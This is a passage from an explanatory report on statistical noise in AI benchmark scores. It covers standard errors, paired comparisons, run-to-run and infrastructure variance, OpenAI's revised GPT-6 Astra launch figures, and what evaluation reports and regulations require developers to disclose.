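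The grader can be wrong too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath set when it revised its hardest mathematics problems in June 2026. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives one example of the effect on scores. After correcting a faulty problem, Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it.

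Agent tests also depend on the computers, because a model can fail a task when its machine runs out of memory.

### The standard error of one score

The standard error estimates how far a score typically lands from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test where every answer is either right or wrong:

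standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. DeepSWE has 113 tasks and Astra scored 0.741, so the standard error is 0.041, or 4.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so Astra's runs from about 66% to 82%. Every other score in OpenAI's DeepSWE row falls inside that range.

For the gap between two models that took separate tests, the formula is

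standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Sol's standard error is 4.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is 5.9. Astra's 1.4-point lead is about a quarter of that. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, so Astra would need a lead of about 11.5 points.

That is too pessimistic, because it assumes that each model tried each task once and that the two models faced different tasks.

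### Comparing the models task by task

Astra and Sol attempted the same 113 tasks. If the tasks happened to be easy, both scores went up, and some of the luck cancels when a tester subtracts one from the other. Miller's paired formula uses this. It takes the difference d between the two models' scores on each task, and then

paired standard error = √(variance of d / n)

On a pass-or-fail test with one run each, d is zero on every task where the models get the same result, so only the tasks where they differ add noise. Suppose Astra passed 84 tasks and Sol 82, a lead of 1.8 points.

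| Tasks where the results differ | Only Astra passes | Only Sol passes | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 23 | 21 | 5.9 points |
| 22 | 12 | 10 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.8 points |

With 44 disagreements, the models' successes are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the standard error. The standard error shrinks as the models agree on more tasks, but a two-task lead is well within the noise in every row.

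Totals don't show how often two models agree. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 33 solved tasks each on Snorkel AI's software engineering leaderboard (Snorkel AI, 2026). Snorkel checked for a mistake and found that the tie was a coincidence. All three models had solved 13 of the tasks, and at least one had solved 55, so on average two of these models got different results on 28 tasks.

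Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one run per model, the paired standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference on DeepSWE is about 4 points rather than 5.9, so Astra's lead over Sol is about a third of a standard error.

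An outsider needs the results for each task to do the exact calculation. Datacurve's benchmark has a public set of 36,289 pass-or-fail results, but readers have only the totals for OpenAI's internal tests.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a single run that passes 83 scores 73.5% and one that passes 84 scores 74.3%. Astra's 74.1% must therefore be an average, which fits the leaderboard's four runs per model.

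The origin of Sol's 72.7% is less clear. LLM Reference traces it to OpenAI's July launch table, not to the leaderboard. It doesn't match any whole number of passes in one to four complete runs, but it would fit five runs (411 of 565) or four runs with one attempt excluded (328 of 451). OpenAI may therefore have put scores from two different testers side by side.

Averaging over K runs reduces only some of the noise:

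variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance / K) / n

The variance between tasks comes from some tasks being harder than others, and more runs don't reduce it. In Miller's worked example, where tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain to be solved, four runs per task halve the total variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. Putting Astra's 452 attempts into the formula as if DeepSWE had 452 tasks would therefore give a standard error of 2.1 points, which is too small.

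Wang found that when two models are compared in a paired design, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks, so averaging over runs makes the gap between them much less noisy. In Wang's statistical model, run-to-run noise alone adds about 4 points to the standard error of a DeepSWE gap with one run per model, and about 2 points with four. With some allowance for the choice of tasks, a standard error of 2 to 3 points seems about right. Astra's lead over Sol is less than one standard error. Its 6.7-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is more than two, and is probably real if the two testers' setups were similar.

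Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise by running three open-weight models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 attempts in all. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. For a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, but it did not help, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences.

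In agent tests, a small early difference between attempts can grow into a different result. One model made two attempts at a task from the web framework Django, and the first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

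Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical amount of noise on 500 tasks, a tester needs nine runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each run should be about twice as noisy, and by the same method, detecting a 1.4-point gap would take about 80 runs of each model. Fable 5 cost $21.63 per task on the leaderboard in June, and at that price 80 runs of it would cost almost $200,000. The open-weight models in the study were far behind the frontier, and stronger models' scores may vary less between runs.

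Adding tasks is more efficient, if somebody can write them. Miller estimates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. The calculation seems to contain an error, because it uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, while Miller's own assumptions give 1/12. The corrected answer is about 730 questions, still more than six times as many as DeepSWE has.

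### Six points from the computers alone

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing setup. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results of running the same Claude model in the same harness with six different allowances of memory and processing power.

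The benchmark specifies recommended resources for each task. Anthropic's system treated these as strict limits and stopped any task that exceeded them, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system enforced them less strictly.

| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | starting point |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear change |
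| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. This may matter for DeepSWE, whose leaderboard excludes attempts that end in infrastructure errors. If most of those attempts would have failed, excluding them raises the score slightly. Above three times the recommended amount, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and never reach the limit.

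So the setup can favour one model's approach over another's, and repeating the test on the same machines will not remove that advantage. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Giving the model five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when it is busy, but they have not measured this.

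In a post, Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That seems sensible, but it is probably too lenient for small tests. The post puts ordinary sampling error at 1 to 2 points. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, and a score of 80% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points for a single run. Error from differences in setup adds to this sampling error.

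### What release reports print

Error bars are rare in release reports. When Miller wrote in 2024, the notable exception was Meta's Llama 3 report, which gave confidence intervals for many tests. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP, and concluded that Meta's intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow. Wang points out that the intervals were too wide for comparing models, because Meta did not pair their results question by question.

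The tables in OpenAI's post on Astra have no error bars and don't give the number of runs. Footnotes give a few details, such as the 20 software flaws in one of the exploit tests. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls one difference in factual accuracy "within error bars". It also says it took most other developers' scores from published results or public leaderboards. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in the earlier Fable 5 card, Anthropic averaged its own scores over five trials unless it said otherwise.

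DeepSWE lets readers compare several developers on one test. These are the runs behind each score, as far as LLM Reference has recorded them.

| Model | Score | Tester | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | not recorded |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | not recorded |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot | not recorded |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | 5 |
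| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | 4 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 73.7% | MiniMax | not recorded |
| LongCat-2.5 | 64.6% | Meituan | 3 |

Some developers may give the number of runs in a model card that LLM Reference did not use. No multiple of 1/113 rounds to 79.0%, 75.5% or 73.7%, so Meta, Moonshot and MiniMax must have averaged several runs or left something out. Google's 77.9% is 88 of 113, which would fit a single run. But LongCat's 64.6% is 73 of 113 and is an average of three runs, so a match does not show that a score came from a single run.

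Error bars of the same length can mean different things on different leaderboards. theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026), a post on Hacker News, reproduces Datacurve's June leaderboard, with Fable 5 at 70% ± 4 and GPT-5.5 at 67% ± 6. Epoch AI describes these as run-to-run intervals, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Including it would widen Fable 5's interval to about ± 7. On Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across runs.

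### The scores that changed after Astra's launch

OpenAI published its post on Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back a couple of hours later with different numbers. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune.

| Score | First version | Later that day | 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
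| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (recent flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The hallucination and FrontierMath edits made Astra look better against its rivals, and they were in place when most readers could first open the post. The ExploitBench edit helped Sol. OpenAI also raised the HealthBench Professional scores of two Claude models, Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%, and raised Astra's score on a coding test by 0.2 points. TNW's description of the pattern, that it "runs mostly one way", is fair for the afternoon of the launch, but OpenAI later reversed the edits that helped Astra most, and the ones that lasted mainly helped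 Anthropic. In a later copy of the post, Fable 5's FrontierMath score is also higher, at 90.2% instead of 87.8%.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said the edits were meant to give its best estimate of what users can get. This explanation fits some of the edited rows better than others.

Noise could plausibly explain the drop on FrontierMath. Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 it keeps private, so each is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1 went from 36 solved to 32, then 34, then back to 36. A model can easily solve different problems on two runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took an earlier version of the test twice and solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. Under Wang's model, the gap between two runs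 at Fable 5.1's level has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the 10-point fall from 36 to 32 is unusual but not remarkable.

Those four problems still matter for the comparison, because an edit within the noise was enough to turn Astra's inconclusive lead into a significant one. Astra solved 40 of the 41. If Fable 5.1 solved 36, there are at least four problems that only Astra solved. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favor the same model one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that Astra is better. If Fable 5.1 solved only 32, at least eight disagreements favor Astra, and the chance of a split that uneven is at most about 2%.

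Noise explains the hallucination rates less well. Both models' rates fell by two or three points together and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two versions of the test or two sets of results.

For ExploitBench, OpenAI told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol, and in a footnote it attributes the 5.5% to the turn limit. Both explanations could be true, but neither involves noise.

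Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores, a practice called "benchmaxxing", and that this helps their marketing. They also said Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions. The second criticism is stronger. The archived copies don't show why OpenAI reran any tests, but without the number of questions nobody can calculate a standard error for 4.2% or 2%, or tell whether the difference between them is larger than the noise.

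Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised. He said that the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test. Some companies already do this, including Anthropic, which lists its corrections by date in the system card for Fable 5. In one from June, Anthropic admitted that it had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that was not yet in place for the published scores. OpenAI's post has no such list, so Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from archived copies.

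## What should a report disclose, and how much do developers disclose?

OpenAI published a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra without saying how many questions it was based on. Researchers and government bodies have written several lists of what a report on a model's tests should contain, and at least one includes the number of test items. Nearly all of these lists are voluntary. Studies that compare published results with such lists find large gaps, although some of the information missing from a database may be in the developer's own document.

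### From model cards to checklists

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that a developer publishes with a model, giving basic details, test results and information about risks. One of its main aims was to show whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people, such as people of different sexes or skin types. The format is older than GPT-3, so it has no place for a prompt, a reasoning effort setting or a harness.

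The most detailed checklist for reporting test results, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives, so about 23 apply to a typical test. Under the checklist, developers should state the number of test items, how they graded the answers and, if an AI model did the grading, whether anyone compared it with human graders. They should name the exact model version, the active safeguards, and what they did to get the model's best performance (elicitation). They should also report the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions, and describe the people in any human baseline.

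The last group of questions is about interpretation. Developers should say what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and how long their staff had to study the results before release. Most of the checklist would suit a coding test like DeepSWE just as well.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of general guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level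 results". Results for each task would let outsiders check many close rankings.

The Princeton researchers studied 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. They want reports to also disclose how much results vary between runs on each task, because a model that always fails the same tasks is much easier for users to work around than one with the same score that fails different tasks each time.

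In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, but it is the most specific of these documents about record-keeping. Under the guidance, evaluators should record the model version, the company whose servers ran it, the exact version of the test code and every setting, and should print the reasoning effort beside the result.

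The guidance also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On DeepSWE this would leave between 23 and 34 tasks for the final score. A score of 74% on that many tasks has a standard error of 8 or 9 points for a single run, about twice that of the full test. For a test this small, tuning on a different benchmark would probably be better.

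Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for release reports:

1. For each part of the model presented as new, report a comparison with and without it, or say that nobody ran one.
2. Report more than one run, or say that there was only one.
3. Rerun the comparison models under one setup, and mark any copied scores.
4. Make the model available for outside evaluation, and report any that took place.
5. Report the mixture of training data, the amount of it and the computation used.
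6. Separate new parts from borrowed ones, and give the origin and usual name of each borrowed part.
7. Describe how the model's code differs from that of the most similar open model.

The third and fourth rules apply most directly to benchmark tables. In the second rule, "run" mainly means training the model again, which costs far more than repeating a test. The other rules help readers work out why a model scores well, which they cannot learn from comparing finished models.

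Developers have not widely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published scores from existing databases and builds a page for each model and benchmark. The software shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it conflict. The framework is based on a review of 52 papers, and interviews with 12 specialists helped refine it.

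| Proposal | Test conditions | Noise | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2019) | The test data and the measures used | How the developer estimated variation | Results for different groups of people |
| STREAM (2025) | Model version, safeguards, elicitation, grading | Number of runs and uncertainty | A human baseline, or a reason for having none |
| NIST draft (January 2026) | The full protocol and its settings | Confidence intervals or standard errors | A protocol that allows fair comparison between models |
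| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Temperature and answer length; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits | Flags gaps above 5% without allowing for sampling error | Who reported each score, and how the setups differed |
| Seven rules (November 2026) | One setup for all models | More than one run, or a statement that there was one | Copied scores marked |

STREAM's checklist and the seven rules don't cover how a company draws its charts, so OpenAI's GPT-5 launch charts, which had bars that didn't match their labels, would not have violated either.

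### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for these models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool, but companies that sign it accept specific duties. The Commission's enforcement powers, such as requests for information, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

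An appendix on testing in the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", according to the International Network's summary. Roughly, this means that the test measures what it should, the result carries over to real use, and somebody else could get the same result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises another provision, Appendix 3.2, as requiring "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation". Under-elicitation means testing a model so poorly that it scores below its real ability. The examples of good elicitation include computation, tools, scaffolding (the harness) and prompts, which also affect scores in launch tables.

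These duties concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons, so they may not cover a developer's score on DeepSWE. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a note from the law firm BCLP, signatories give a model report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The Code asks them to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

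The Code also gives benchmark scores some legal weight. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, but the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Comparable performance on benchmarks is part of that second judgement. A developer could therefore gain from a score no higher than an older model's, whereas in a launch post it gains from a high score, so the provision on elicitation has to guard against the temptation to test badly.

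US rules require less. The NIST guidance is voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The act does not prescribe details such as the number of runs or the wording of prompts, and it does not cover ordinary benchmark tables.

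### What developers' documents contain

The most careful check of developers' own documents covers only three reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finishing.

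OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. A report that combined the best example of each practice from these reports would score 16 of 23, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For instance, only Google DeepMind printed confidence intervals on a virology test, but unlike the other two, it gave no human baseline. None of the three printed an example question, described its elicitation in full, or said what result would have changed its conclusion.

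The models are now several generations old, and the companies could not have followed STREAM because it didn't exist yet. The researchers also marked the reports against a checklist they had helped to write. But they chose reports that were among the most detailed available, and the companies had a chance to object.

A missing detail in a report can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the recommendation came out after its report, but it had not warned readers that the easier version might no longer separate the models.

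Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which is much more worrying than an improvement over earlier Gemini models. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one test than Gemini had.

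Türkoğlu's study covers more reports but applies fewer criteria to each. Of the 40 reports on open-weight models, 24 met none of the five rules that the study could measure, and no report met more than three. Four reports, all from before 2024, mentioned more than one training run. Only one disclosed all three of the data mixture, the amount of data and the computation. These scores are a little harsh, since a report met the first rule only if it tested every part it presented as new, and admitting that a test had not been run did not count. Türkoğlu's AI coders also agreed poorly about the data mixture.

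The reports leave out different things. OLMoE, an open model whose report met three of the rules, came with full training details and the developer's own tests of every rival, but not the number of runs or any outside evaluation. Mistral 7B came with reruns and an outside evaluation, but its developer didn't describe the training data.

### What the database figures mean

Reuel and colleagues have by far the largest dataset, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test. An ordinary test needs only two such fields, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and the limits of the run were always missing.

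The measure is lenient in that a result can pass without the wording of the prompt. But a blank field in the database doesn't prove that the developer withheld the information. Reuel and colleagues say a field can be blank by choice or because nobody captured the information. Their software collects data from public leaderboards, records contributed by volunteers and the output of standard testing programs. Google's methodology note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gives settings for most of its benchmarks, but the fields stay blank if nobody has copied those settings into the database.

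This matters most when comparing developers with outsiders. The database has both a developer's score and a third party's score for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' rows had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the third parties' rows had 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap in disclosure is worse when developers report their own scores.

A figure of exactly zero across many developers suggests that the method of collection is partly responsible. Testing programs record the temperature automatically, so a third party's result can come with its settings. A developer's score more often starts as a number in a table, with the settings in a footnote or an appendix. Finding out how much developers left out would require checking their documents for the 180 cases. STREAM's reviewers did check developers' documents and found incomplete elicitation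 details in all three, so developers do omit some details, though how much is unknown.

The figure for documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark had three of its 28 fields filled (10.7%), but the software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark is therefore probably one with no match, and its makers may still have published a good paper.

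The dataset also shows that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark have a score from one party only. Cross-checks are therefore rare, and scores could be compared for only about 900 pairings. The single party is usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard, rather than the developer. Developers were apparently the only source for 15.1% of pairings in agent tests, 12.5% in general tests and 0.8% in safety tests.

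Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The comparison doesn't account for chance, so noise must explain some of those differences. The rest presumably come from different setups, but readers can't check this when reports omit the settings.

### What independent testers add

Independent testers such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize have less reason than developers to favor a particular model. Epoch AI revealed the gap between the o3 that OpenAI previewed and the one it sold, and ARC Prize labelled each of its two scores for Astra with the harness used.

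Outside testers can also keep their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme to test models on data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

However, testers can only examine what they have access to. A survey of current practice in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and commercially available products. When a company does grant deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the tester publishes. Testing a model on secret questions also reveals them to its provider, which is why ARC Prize would not test Fable 5 under Anthropic's rules on keeping prompts.

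Some testers publish their own terms, so readers can see what they have promised, although the developer still controls access. SecureBio, which assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and has published reports separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

Cost limits testers too. At the price on Datacurve's June leaderboard, four runs of Fable 5 at one effort setting on all 113 DeepSWE tasks would cost about $9,800. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $359,000 in total, which makes its policy of one run per setting easier to understand. The International Network does not say which of its recommendations a tester with little money should follow first.

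Results from outside testers also tend to come out after the launch coverage, as they did for o3, because most of these testers have to wait until a model is on sale.

Independent testers also choose settings. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond were far apart only because it counted refusals in two ways. An independent score is free of the developer's interest but still depends on the tester's choices, so the same questions about harness, effort and number of runs apply.

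The International Network advises testers to compare their first results with the developer's scores and investigate any large difference. This is sensible because a provider may be serving a compressed or wrongly configured copy of an open model. But a tester who looks for faults only when a score is lower than the developer's will mostly find errors that lowered scores. Checking surprisingly high scores as carefully would avoid this bias.

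Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is, and that raising a score is expensive but better understood than deciding what to measure. Brundage and colleagues want to add something closer to a financial audit, in which independent experts see confidential material and publish their conclusions. They say the two most rigorous of their four audit levels aren't feasible yet.

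### Reasons for disclosing less

The strongest reason to withhold details is that they could help an attacker. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts information from biological safety tests into three groups. It treats headline findings and public benchmark results as fit to publish, in-depth methods as suitable for sharing within trusted networks, and a model's specific weaknesses as private.

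McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Danger is therefore a good reason to show the details to fewer people, but a weak reason to leave out any mention of them. It is also irrelevant to ordinary details, such as how many times a company ran GPQA Diamond.

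Developers may also fear that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test, which is a real risk of publishing a whole benchmark. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example question would keep most of the benefit of secrecy. Disclosing the number of questions, the number of runs and the effort setting reveals no answers, so the fear of leaks can't explain why OpenAI left out the size of its hallucination test.

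Time pressure excuses some reporting errors. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies producing reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many teams testing at once, so errors on launch day are understandable. But companies can correct a web page later, and the settings of a finished run should already be in its logs. If a company cannot find those settings, that is a more serious problem than an incomplete table.

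The expense of repeated runs is a better excuse, and Türkoğlu allows for it, since a developer can say that a result comes from a single run without doing any more computation. Disclosing that a score was copied takes no computation either, only a mark beside the score.

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The concern applies most clearly to training data and methods, and perhaps to parts of a company's own harness, but hardly to reasoning effort, which customers choose for themselves. When a developer has to withhold something, Türkoğlu advises naming it so that readers know what they can't check.

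One practical objection, raised by Reuel and colleagues, is that new forms repeat work developers have already done for their system cards. A developer could avoid the extra forms by publishing its settings once, in a machine-readable file beside the results table. That would also show how much of the 0.0% was due only to problems collecting the data.

None of these reasons explains why developers leave out details that are easy to report, harmless and already in their logs. Türkoğlu suggests that incentives play a part, but notes that the study didn't measure them. A claim labelled "single run" or "not tested" looks weaker than the same claim without the label, so a company that adds the label is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. A common template could reduce that disadvantage by making everyone's gaps equally visible. NIST released draft templates for public AI documentation in July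 2026 and took comments until mid-September, but a voluntary template will have this effect only if the main rivals all use it.
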